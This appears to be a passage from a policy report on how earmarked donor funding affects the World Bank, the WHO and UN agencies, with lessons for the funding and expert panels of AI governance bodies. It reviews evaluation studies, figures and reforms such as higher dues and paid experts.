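The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) reviewed the whole system in *Trust Fund Support for Development* (2011). Donors paid $57.5 billion into trust funds at the Bank between the 2002 and 2010 financial years, and for most of that time they gave more to these funds than to IDA. But more than half of the money went into funds such as the Global Fund, which the Bank only holds and pays out on instruction. The funds that Bank staff managed provided about 8% of what the Bank paid out to recipient countries in 2008–10.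 Their share of the budget for the Bank's own work, such as preparing projects and writing studies, was larger and rose from 14% in 2002–04 to 23% in 2008–10.

### Why donors and the Bank both wanted them

The Bank set up its first trust fund in 1960 for a project in Pakistan, but donors rarely used trust funds for the next 30 years. After the Cold War, according to Heinzel and colleagues, donors took up aims that included promoting democracy and human rights, controlling migration and protecting the global environment. The Bank's usual loans to individual governments suited few of these aims. A government has little reason to borrow for work that mainly benefits other countries, and some places, such as Timor-Leste as it became independent, could not borrow at all. Donors also turned to a trust fund in the 1990s to cover the gap when the United States withheld contributions to the Bank to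 press for reforms.

IEG's evaluators asked officials from eight donors why they used trust funds.

| Reason | Donors that gave it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| To fill gaps in the system of multilateral aid | 8 |
| To direct money to priority issues or countries | 6 |
| To expand their own aid beyond what their staff could manage | 5 |
| To influence the Bank | 5 |
| To attract more money for a cause | 4 |

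Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom were especially keen to influence the Bank. French officials objected that money given for this purpose does not necessarily support what the Bank's board wants. Reinsberg found that medium-sized donors sought more influence through trust funds than the largest donors did. The American representative on the board told Reinsberg that the United States, as the largest shareholder, had other ways to influence the Bank, and a country with few votes has more reason to try to bypass the board.

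The way donors run their own aid agencies also seems to affect their use of trust funds. In *Donor bureaucratic organization and the pursuit of performance-based aid*, Dietrich, Reinsberg and Steinwand (2022) argue that agencies run on performance targets prefer trust funds because the funds report results frequently against set indicators. Britain, Canada and the United States have greatly increased their participation since 1996, while France, Germany and Japan have been more reluctant. Canadian and Australian officials said the funds gave the "best value for money". A French official said France preferred to build up the recipient's own government.

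*Organizational reform and the rise of trust funds* (Reinsberg 2017) traces the Bank staff's own reasons for seeking trust funds to a reorganisation in 1997. The reform weakened the budgets of the headquarters units that specialise in subjects such as health or energy. These units then raised trust funds for their subjects and passed the money to regional units, which ran the projects. The Bank had almost no funds of this type in 1999 and 110 in 2010. The regional units had also lost administrative money, and grants from these funds could pay for preparing and supervising projects. The increase was partly due to donors offering more money for global causes, but the reform gave staff a strong incentive to ask for it.

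### Performance and supervision costs

Heinzel and colleagues tested whether donors' control makes the work worse or more expensive. They expected both, because staff who raise money and report to donors have less time for the projects. Their data cover 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020 at five organisations: the World Bank, the African, Asian and Caribbean development banks, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). They counted a project as earmarked if any of its money was earmarked.

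Evaluators had rated how well each organisation did its part of the job, which the World Bank scores from 1 (very unsatisfactory) to 6 (very satisfactory). Comparing simple averages would be misleading, because donors earmark more money for some countries and sectors than for others, and some of these are harder to work in. The analysis therefore uses fixed effects, which remove the average differences between countries, sectors and project start years. For example, an earmarked project in a country at war does not count against earmarking just because projects there generally go badly.

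Donors may tend to earmark money for politically attractive but badly conceived projects, which would score poorly whether or not the earmark created extra work. Fixed effects do not correct for this, so the researchers used the type of loan as an instrument, meaning something that affects the likelihood of earmarking but has no other connection with performance. The Bank had 17 types of loan, and trust funds were involved in about 80% of traditional investment loans but only about 35% of loans that support a government's general policies. If a project has an earmark mainly because of its loan type, the earmark is less likely to reflect a donor's fondness for that particular project.

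Some types of loan perform better than others for reasons unrelated to earmarks. The analysis adjusts for this using the average rating of other projects with the same type of loan in the same year, but the adjustment must be nearly complete. The result for performance could fail if loan types had a separate effect about 15% as large as the estimated effect of earmarking, and the result for cost could fail at about 6%. The simpler comparison with fixed effects does not depend on the instrument and gives results in the same direction.

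In that simpler comparison, earmarked World Bank projects scored about 0.06 points lower on the six-point scale than comparable core-funded ones. That is equivalent to six out of every 100 earmarked projects dropping by one point. The difference is small, though Heinzel and colleagues say that effects of this size are typical in studies using these ratings.

The difference in cost is much larger. Earmarked projects cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise, according to data on roughly 3,090 World Bank projects. Supervision is only part of a project's cost, so the total need not rise by half. The extra spending may be one reason the loss in performance is so small. In investment projects, the Bank seems to make up for some of the burden by assigning more staff time. In shorter loans that go straight into a government's budget, the extra spending is smaller and ratings appear to fall further.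 The estimates for the two groups are too imprecise to be sure of this.

The lower ratings apply to the Bank's own work on the projects. There was no statistically significant difference in whether projects achieved their objectives. The finding of lower ratings holds if only the two highest ratings count as success, but not if "moderately satisfactory" counts too. Donors can also co-finance a project, paying for part of it directly instead of through a trust fund. Co-financed projects showed no loss of performance, although their costs appeared to rise.

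Of the five organisations, only the World Bank and the African Development Bank show a statistically significant loss. The estimates for the Asian and Caribbean banks are also negative, but the Caribbean bank contributed just 14 projects. IFAD's earmarked projects scored slightly higher than its core-funded ones. Heinzel and colleagues suggest that this is because IFAD's donors can raise their core contributions freely. Elsewhere, governments tend to keep their core contributions in a customary proportion to one another's, so a government that wants to give more may earmark the extra money. At IFAD, earmarks may therefore have less to do with control. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on an interview with one IFAD official, and the small difference in scores could be due to chance.

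This study measures performance and cost, which don't show whether earmarks displaced the Bank's priorities. Staff can supervise a project well even if only the donor wanted it.

However, the cost could affect priorities indirectly. According to Barder and colleagues, the Bank deliberately set its trust fund fees in 2015 below what the funds cost to run. If the fee does not cover the extra supervision, either the core budget pays for it or the project gets too little. When the core budget pays, an earmark can draw core money towards the donor's topic, whereas offsetting would move core money away from it. Nobody seems to have measured how much money this moves.

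### Where the money goes

In the 2023 study, a larger share of earmarked projects than of core-funded projects were in agriculture, health, education and water. IEG, which counted spending instead of projects, found that public administration and law received more than a third of the money from the trust funds the Bank manages, followed by education, then health and social services. Earmarked and core money clearly go to somewhat different work, but a development bank would hardly have neglected these sectors without pressure from donors.

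Projects meant to raise economic growth quickly, such as roads, power and farming, made up about 15% of core-funded projects approved between 1995 and 2014 and about 11% of trust-funded ones. When projects are split into just two categories, growth and everything else, the mismatch score between the core-funded and trust-funded sets is 0.04. These categories are so broad that a donor could change the mix of projects within "everything else" without affecting the score.

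Barder and colleagues found that trust funds divided their spending among regions much as IDA did. Individual donors, notably Australia, had strong regional preferences, but these largely cancelled out. The differences are clearer by country. Nearly half of all contributions to the funds active in 2019 were for single countries, and Afghanistan and Palestine accounted for around two thirds of that money, or roughly 30% of the total. Trust funds were also less focused on low-income countries than IDA was, partly because donors use them to help places that IDA cannot. This difference may therefore reflect a gap in the Bank's rules as much as a distortion of its priorities.

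IEG also compared 36 trust-funded programmes with the Bank's written strategies for their sectors and found that eight programmes diverged. One paid only for polio vaccines, while the Bank's strategy called for a broader approach to health services. This is the most direct evidence on whether earmarked programmes followed the Bank's stated priorities, and it suggests that most did. The test is weak, though, because a sector strategy leaves room for many projects, and a project can fit it without being among the most urgent.

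The fit was worse in individual countries. Funds for a single country generally suited its plans, but global funds often did not. Rwandan officials, for example, saw AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria as part of wider problems in their health system, and struggled to persuade the Global Fund to pay for the system as a whole.

Bank staff contributed to the problem. The Bank agrees a strategy with each country that sets out what it will work on there. One manager told the evaluators that staff whose subject had been left out were the ones who went "looking for trust-fund funding", and that this led to studies the country did not need. In such cases, staff used earmarked money to get around the agreed priorities. Earmarked money can therefore shift a programme even if the donor has no view about that country. How often this happened is unclear from the manager's account.

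Donors brought new subjects into the Bank. Nordic governments wanted more work on human rights and set up a fund for it, which the board eventually approved. A trust fund manager told Reinsberg that the focus on measurable results, which donors such as the Netherlands had promoted, also became normal practice. But the Bank turned down American funding tied to a particular approach to preventing HIV, because the conditions conflicted with its rules. A legal adviser thought it "very hard" to change the Bank's policy agenda through trust funds, while other staff said that the funds visibly shaped its work. Both could be right if it is easier for donors to add subjects than to change the Bank's main policies.

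The Bank and its borrowers also adjust to earmarks, which complicates all these comparisons. If a donor offers grants for primary schools, a government may use its IDA loans for universities instead. The final pattern of spending already includes such changes. According to Barder and colleagues, a country such as India can neutralise an earmark almost completely, but a poor country with a weak finance ministry may be unable to.

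### Whether earmarks bring extra money

Donors told IEG's evaluators that money for trust funds generally came out of a fixed aid budget. The exception was the United States, where officials said Congress might add to the total for a popular cause. The evaluators found no clear evidence that trust funds increased the world's aid, but virtually no trade-off with IDA either, because contributions to both had grown at nearly the same rate. Most likely, much of the money would otherwise have gone through donors' own aid programmes. In that case, trust funds could have brought the Bank more money without increasing total aid to poor countries.

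IEG's data end in 2010. By the 2017 replenishment, IDA was growing by borrowing on financial markets, while donors' direct contributions had fallen slightly. Barder and colleagues calculate that moving all comparable trust-fund money into IDA would raise those contributions by nearly 40%. They call this an upper limit because some of the funds work where IDA cannot. The estimate also assumes that donors would still give the money if they lost control of it, and nobody knows whether they would. IEG asked the Bank to lead a study comparing trust funds with ordinary multilateral funding, and was still recommending one several years later.

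### Trust funds and local growth

Heinzel and Reinsberg (2024), in *Trust funds and the sub-national effectiveness of development aid*, looked for effects in local economic output instead of in evaluators' ratings. They divided the world into squares of 50 by 50 kilometres and used existing estimates of each square's total annual output. They then mapped 681 World Bank projects intended to raise growth quickly, 412 with trust-fund money and 269 without. Their basic analysis compares the change in a square's output once a project was paying out money there with changes in other squares over the same period.

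That method works only if the squares would have followed similar paths without the projects. They probably would not have, because the Bank tended to choose places that were already doing poorly. Heinzel and Reinsberg therefore repeated the comparison in several ways.

| Comparison | Core-funded projects | Trust-funded projects |
|---|---|---|
| All squares, before and after | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Squares with a project under way and squares still waiting for approved money | 8.5% | 5.9% |
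| Squares weighted to match on output in the previous five years | 27% | 7% |
| Only squares next to one with a project | 3.0% | 1.7% |

The percentages are estimated increases in local output, converted from the study's coefficients. In the second row, they are the difference between places with active projects and places still waiting for one. The article's text gives 27% as 275%, which appears to be a misprint.

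Core-funded projects have larger effects than trust-funded projects in every row. The size of the advantage is much less certain, ranging from less than one and a half times the effect of trust-funded projects to almost four times. The comparison between neighbouring squares is probably the safest, because the edges of the squares have nothing to do with politics or geography. It also gives the smallest effects for both kinds of project.

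The difference may have other explanations. The main analysis records only whether a square had a project, so it counts small and large projects the same and does not separate projects that received a little trust-fund money from those that depended on it. Heinzel and Reinsberg think the difference arises because donors' wishes and reporting rules leave staff less freedom to adapt to local conditions. They compared the written objectives of the two groups of projects and found no sign that those of trust-funded projects emphasized social or environmental aims more, which makes it less likely that donors had asked for something other than growth.

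The result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study, in which earmarked projects were not significantly worse at achieving their objectives. Growth projects may be unusual, since they make up only about an eighth of the Bank's projects, or evaluators may miss effects that appear in economic data. Until someone explains the difference, the direction of the growth result deserves more weight than its size.

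### The case for earmarking

Much of the defence of earmarking depends on what donors would otherwise do with the money. The studies compare earmarked projects with core-funded ones, but many donors would have spent the money through their own agencies. Heinzel and Reinsberg say trust-funded projects may still do better than projects run by those agencies. If so, earmarking is better than a government working alone, even if a core contribution would have been better still.

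Earmarks have also paid for work that the Bank's ordinary system could not support. After the 2004 tsunami, a shared trust fund financed reconstruction in the Indonesian province of Aceh and gave donors a way to coordinate. In Bangladesh and Ethiopia, trust funds kept basic services funded when donors did not want to give money directly to the governments. IEG considered the funds "indispensable" in emergencies, and the Bank's managers agreed.

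Another argument for trust funds is that a few interested donors can pay for an experiment before everyone else is convinced. About a third of the trust funds in IEG's sample aimed to test or spread new ideas. One programme, begun in 2003, tested paying private companies only after they had delivered a service. If such a trial fails, other members don't bear the cost. New ideas are riskier, so pilots may make earmarking look worse than it is, although Heinzel and colleagues adjusted for whether a project was a pilot.

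Donors can also use earmarks to get around a divided board, when they want the whole organisation to do more on a subject but know that most members will not agree to pay. The objection is that those members may have good reasons to refuse, and that most of them cannot afford trust funds of their own. Some middle-income countries wanted the board to approve every fund for this reason. Barder and colleagues add that each new fund makes the underlying problem less urgent, so members put off changing the Bank's rules. They warn of a gradual "hollowing out", in which an organisation that belongs to all its members becomes a contractor for a few.

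The last argument for earmarking is that it reassures taxpayers. A British minister defended sending aid for Afghanistan through the Bank's trust funds because they paid out only against receipts, which gave the public some confidence in how their money was spent. Heinzel and colleagues cite research finding that voters tend to prefer earmarked aid. But the reporting that reassures voters also helps make earmarked projects expensive, and the donors most concerned with value for money are also the most attracted to earmarks. Sweden and Belgium have decided to limit their use of earmarks.

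### What carries over to an AI body

An AI body that produces reports and tools does not inspect roads or recover loans, so there is little reason to expect the same 50% increase in its supervision costs. The increase could be smaller because a report is simpler to oversee. It could also be proportionally larger, because many of the tasks that come with a grant take about as long for a small grant as for a large one. Two weeks of an official's time on a donor's paperwork would take up very little of a $20 million project's budget but a good part of a $50,000 study's.

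The Bank's research is a closer comparison than its loans. Trust funds paid for 32% of its spending on core "knowledge products", such as studies and advice, and Reinsberg's interviewees worried most about donors in this area. In the 2013 financial year, Britain paid for almost all the work on the *World Development Report*, the Bank's best-known publication, and this funding caused heated arguments on the board. Staff complained that several donors, including the Swedish, British and Norwegian aid agencies, sometimes wanted to clear reports. A programme manager said that donors had asked to comment on research results before publication.

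By contrast, Bank staff had few objections to donors joining their visits to projects in the field. A donor who visits a school may have useful local knowledge, while one who reads a draft can ask for a different conclusion. The interviews record requests and complaints, but no case in which a donor changed a finding. They do suggest that donors could influence an AI body's reports in other ways than by choosing the topic. A donor might pay for a report on a subject that every member wanted and still shape what it says.

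The Bank also has a large budget of its own, which most AI bodies lack, so it can turn down donors' money. One of its regional coordinators told Reinsberg that donors "push hard" but that staff refuse money that does not fit their plans. The UN's AI panel is in a much weaker position to refuse, because its secretariat says it could not have done its work without four donors.

Repeating the 2023 study for AI bodies would be difficult. The study needed thousands of projects and a common rating scale to detect a difference of 0.06 points, and GPAI's largest plan had only 25 projects. With so few projects, even a considerable decline in the quality of AI reports due to earmarking would probably go undetected.

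## Measures tried against dependence on donors and volunteers

The World Bank can refuse a donor's money because it has plenty of its own. Other organisations have tried to reach that position by raising dues or persuading donors to loosen their earmarks. A few have tried paying their experts or publishing their funding gaps.

### Higher dues

In 2022 the WHO's members adopted a plan to raise their dues in steps. A working group of governments, chaired by Björn Kümmel of Germany, proposed it, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO*. Dues had covered 16% of the approved budget in 2020–21. Members aimed to have them cover half of the base budget by 2030–31 at the latest (WHO, 2025). The target is not binding, so members must approve each increase separately. They approved a rise of 20% in 2023 and another in May 2025.

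The table shows the progress so far. Its figures for 2026–27 dues are double the 2026 amounts in Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*, to cover both years, and assume that every member pays.

| Two-year budget | Dues | Base budget | Share from dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25, as approved | $1,148 million | $4,968 million | 23% |
| 2024–25, without unpaid American dues | $887 million | $4,968 million | 18% |
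| 2026–27, if the United States had stayed | $1,386 million | $4,200 million | 33% |
| 2026–27, without the United States | $1,075 million | $4,200 million | 26% |

The first increase in dues should have raised about $191 million. The WHO then wrote off $261 million that it no longer expected from the United States, which left it with less than it would have had before the increase. The share of the base budget covered by dues has since recovered, but about half of the recovery comes from the smaller budget. If the base budget had stayed at its 2024–25 level, the same dues would cover 22% of it.

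Published estimates of the share vary widely. Anderson (2025), in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*, puts it at 40% for 2026–27. A 40% share would require $1.68 billion, more than members would owe even if the United States had stayed, so the figure may include other flexible money. The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, written before the 2026 Assembly, says the share has fallen to 17%, close to the second row of the table.

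At the present pace, dues now look set to miss the target of half the budget. Two more increases of 20% would bring them to about 37% of a $4.2 billion budget, compared with about 48% if the United States were still paying. Reaching half would take two increases of roughly 40%.

In May 2026 the WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the organisation had funded 90% of its base budget and credited the 2022 reform, APAnews reported. The reform's two increases in members' dues helped, but cutting the planned budget by $1.1 billion did more to close the gap. The increases bring in about $330 million more over two years from the remaining members, or 8% of the base budget.

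Each increase in dues needs the consent of governments that may prefer to earmark their money. China resisted the second increase, while the African group supported it. In the end nobody objected, but delegates asked for more efficiency and clearer accounts of spending in return. With the United States gone, China becomes the largest payer of dues. Because dues are set by a formula, a large member can't use them to choose topics, but the organisation still suffers if that member leaves or withholds payment.

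Health Policy Watch's *WHO Needs to Explore Incentives for Flexible Donations* reports a different proposal from Iwunna and colleagues, who argue that encouraging donors to give flexibly might work better than repeatedly asking governments for higher dues. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) offers some support for this. Core gifts were $398 million in March 2025, up from $238 million at the same point in the previous budget. The $160 million increase is nearly as much as the first rise in dues should have produced, and it did not need a vote.

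### What the WHO does with flexible money

Higher dues correct an imbalance only if staff spend the money on areas that attract fewer earmarked gifts. The WHO's figures for March 2025 suggest that staff do this to some extent. Flexible money made up 30% of the funding for health emergencies and 32% for healthier living conditions, compared with a lower share for universal health coverage, which attracts the most earmarked gifts.

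The pattern is less consistent within these broad subjects. The WHO divides its work into 12 "outcomes". Access to essential health services had 111% of its approved budget and still received 38% of the flexible money that went to technical work, while protecting people from financial hardship had 44% of its budget and received 2% of that money.

The WHO explains that essential services have the largest budget of any technical outcome and that members give them high priority. The total also doesn't show local shortages. Headquarters had 172% of its budget for these services, while the office for the Americas had 67%, and the WHO cannot move earmarked money between the two. Some of the flexible money may have gone to offices that were short, but staff also had uses for it other than filling the largest gaps.

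Much of the WHO's flexible money pays salaries. By March 2025 the organization had spent $1.04 billion of it on staff and contractors. It also set aside about $100 million, almost half of the first increase in dues, for a basic presence in its country offices. A permanent official in a country can work on whatever that country needs, so this could well change which topics the WHO works on, but nobody seems to have measured whether it has.

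### Looser earmarks

Donors can also broaden their earmarks. At the WHO, a "thematic" gift supports a general subject, and the organisation decides how to divide the money. The donor still gets reports it can show its auditors. Germany, Norway, Japan, South Korea and the European Commission were among the first to give this way. Thematic gifts came to $363 million in 2022–23, or 6% of voluntary contributions.

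According to the Center for Global Development, gifts with the tightest conditions made up 91% of voluntary contributions by the 2026 Assembly, up from 87% in 2022–23. This increase is hard to reconcile with the growth in core gifts, although the percentages cover all voluntary money, including polio and emergencies, while the core figure is an amount for the base budget. The timing of a few large payments could also move the share by several points. Still, there is no sign of a general shift towards looser earmarks.

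The WHO also loosens donors' restrictions by charging for overheads. It takes a percentage of each gift for administration and may spend that money flexibly. The charge was due to bring in $662 million for the 2024–25 base budget, considerably more than core gifts did. The WHO may charge up to 35%, according to Reddy, Mazhar and Lencucha's *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization and the political economy* (2018), but raising the rate could drive donors to other organisations. This income also depends on earmarked gifts, so when a donor cancels a project, the flexible budget shrinks too.

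World Bank managers have been grouping small trust funds into larger programmes. Suppose five donors each have a $10 million fund for a different disease. If these were combined into one $50 million health programme, staff could move money from malaria to tuberculosis as needs change, and would write one set of reports instead of five. They still could not spend the money on schools. If donors keep telling staff informally what they want, the division of money between diseases may also change little.

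Barder and colleagues call this regrouping a positive step but doubt that it is enough. The Bank has also tried to bring the timetables of trust funds and IDA closer together, so that borrowing governments can see both offers at once. This could help a finance ministry avoid accepting a grant for something it did not much want. There appear to be no figures on how much of the Bank's trust-fund money staff could move between subjects before the reform, or can move now.

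Barder and colleagues are more worried about "windows" inside IDA, which reserve part of the core fund for particular purposes. A window looks like core funding because every donor pays into it, but it leaves less money for IDA to allocate by country performance. A body could therefore report a larger core share while controlling less of its budget.

They would rather make core contributions more attractive to donors. The Bank could publish results that donors can connect with their core contributions, so that ministers have something to show parliament. New trust funds would also go through the Bank's main decision-making bodies, and donors would have to show that the money was extra. They calculate that IDA contributions could rise by around 30% if no donor gave more to trust funds than the median donor does. This assumes that the largest trust fund donors would accept less control and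 still give the money, which has not been tested. Some governments also dislike raising their core contributions faster than other governments raise theirs, a problem IFAD's more flexible rules seem to avoid.

The UN funding compact of 2019 was meant to reduce earmarking. Governments promised to give more core and pooled money, and UN agencies promised to report more openly and work together better. The target was for core money to make up 30% of voluntary funding for development work by 2023. That year, core contributions made up 18.8% of what the UN's development agencies received, according to the summary for the Economic and Social Council. The two percentages may not cover exactly the same money, but the difference is large.

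The UN also decided to charge a 1% levy to discourage tight earmarks. On a $10 million gift, a donor would pay $100,000 to keep control, which is probably too little to change many decisions. Barder and colleagues think such incentives are worth exploring but unlikely to work at the Bank.

### Paying experts

The European Union pays some of the specialists who advise it on AI. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel to help the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the law's rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission invited applications between June and September 2025 and announced the 60 members in June 2026. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required a doctorate or equivalent experience and excluded anyone who worked for, or had a contract with, a company that provides AI systems.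 Members serve for two years and can be reappointed.

Members of the EU's scientific panel of independent experts on AI do not receive a salary. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) provides a fee only to those the AI Office appoints to carry out tasks it has requested. Each task can have a rapporteur, who leads it, and two contributors. At three people a task, the AI Office would have to request 20 tasks before all 60 members could have had one. Other members can claim travel costs. The call for members set no daily rate, so the cost of the arrangement is hard to estimate or compare with a consultant's fee.

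The panel may also start work on its own initiative. Its most important power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a risk across the EU. A majority of members must support the alert. The AI Office pays members to answer its questions, but those who prepare an alert on their own initiative do so as unpaid volunteers. This difference in pay gives the Office some influence over where members spend their time, even if it never tries to affect what they conclude.

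The Commission pays for the panel, selects its members and assigns its tasks, so it has more control than the funders of GPAI or the UN panel. There are some protections. Most members have other jobs, and the Commission must publish their declarations of interests and most of their opinions. It must also consult the panel's chair before assigning a task.

There is little evidence that pay widened the range of applicants to the EU's scientific panel. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) reports "hundreds of applicants" but doesn't break them down by age, employer or country. The UN panel offered no pay and attracted more than 2,600 applicants for 40 places. The UN recruited worldwide and on broader subjects, so the comparison is unfair to the EU, but it does show that prestige can attract many applicants without pay.

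The panel's 60 members include at least one from each of the 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway, and 11 from elsewhere, including Canada, China and the United States. The even spread across Europe results mainly from a quota. Governments pressed for at least one member from each country, if a qualified candidate applied, and at least four fifths of the panel had to come from the EU and its close partners. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, had doubted whether countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could supply suitable experts, but both have a member. The European Commission says that most of the 60 work in universities and others in public bodies, independent research or civil society. Many presumably have employers who would have let them do some of this work anyway.

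Paying the EU panel's members has not ended the reliance on a few well-known people. One member is Yoshua Bengio, who already co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. The two panels have also chosen similar subjects. On 9 October 2026 the EU panel held a special meeting on AI models escaping control, 18 days after the UN panel published a brief on the same problem.

A fee is more likely to help people who cannot afford to volunteer, such as freelancers or researchers whose universities will not give them time. To test this, a body would need data on who applied, who accepted and who did the work. Ideally, it would offer pay for some randomly chosen posts and compare who applies for paid and unpaid ones. For employed academics, paying the university to release them might help more than a personal fee, as Slade and colleagues' proposals for IPCC authors suggest.

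### Publishing the gaps

A body can also show donors which of its approved priorities lack money, provided it has an agreed budget for each one. The WHO's Assembly has approved the whole budget, including the part donors pay for, only since 2014–15. In 2013 it also set up a "financing dialogue", in which governments and other donors discuss how to fund the programme. A public website now shows the money available for each part of the budget and where it came from.

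We can use the WHO's report for March 2025 to calculate a mismatch score against priorities to which members have assigned amounts, which we could not do for GPAI. The funding below includes gifts that the WHO expected but had not yet received.

| Priority | Approved budget, 2024–25 | Funding | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health coverage | $1,966 million | $2,120 million | 108% |
| Health emergencies | $1,214 million | $752 million | 62% |
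| Healthier living conditions | $438 million | $337 million | 77% |
| Management and support to countries | $1,350 million | $1,167 million | 86% |
| Not yet assigned | None | $383 million | |

The score is 0.09 without the unassigned money, and could be between 0.05 and 0.13 depending on where that money went. This is far below the 0.47 for the 2006–07 budget, but that score used disease burden as its standard and compared different categories. Members may also have approved a large budget for health coverage because they knew donors would pay for it, which would make the match look better than it is.

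Grouping the funding into four categories also obscures large differences within them. The same report breaks the funding down by outcome and office, with levels ranging from 17% for protecting people in Africa from financial hardship to 189% for one outcome at headquarters. The WHO calls the underfunded areas "pockets of poverty", as do Kennedy and Thakrar.

Publishing the figures has not closed these gaps. Between September 2024 and March 2025, funding for emergencies rose from 52% to 62% of the approved budget. Emergencies were still the worst-funded priority, and money usually comes in as a budget period goes on, so the rise is weak evidence that donors responded to the figures. The earmarked share of voluntary money hardly fell between 2010–11, before the dialogue began, and 2020–21. Reddy and colleagues cite a critic who dismissed the dialogue as a "smoke screen exercise" while dues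 remained frozen. However, the earmarked share might have been even higher if the figures had not been published.

In its *WHA79* statement at the 2026 Assembly, the European Union acknowledged that the balance between earmarked and flexible money is "also a responsibility of Member States". It still described resources as poorly aligned with priorities and the programme budget as 15% short. A government can accept this and keep its own earmarks, because the published gaps do not oblige any particular donor to fill them.

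Disclosure might even encourage some donors to hold back. The WHO says it sometimes moves flexible money into gaps where it expects no more donations. Donors who can see a gap, and that the WHO is likely to cover it, have less reason to give. But the figures cost little to publish compared with the sums involved, and without them it is much harder to tell whether a priority lacks money or the staff have neglected it.

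Bodies that depend on volunteers could publish a list of approved projects that nobody has agreed to lead, but none of those discussed here appears to do so. GPAI came closest in 2023, when it asked governments to adopt new proposals. A list that named each project's lead and funder, and noted when either was missing, would at least show whether a project was delayed because it lacked a lead or because it lacked money.
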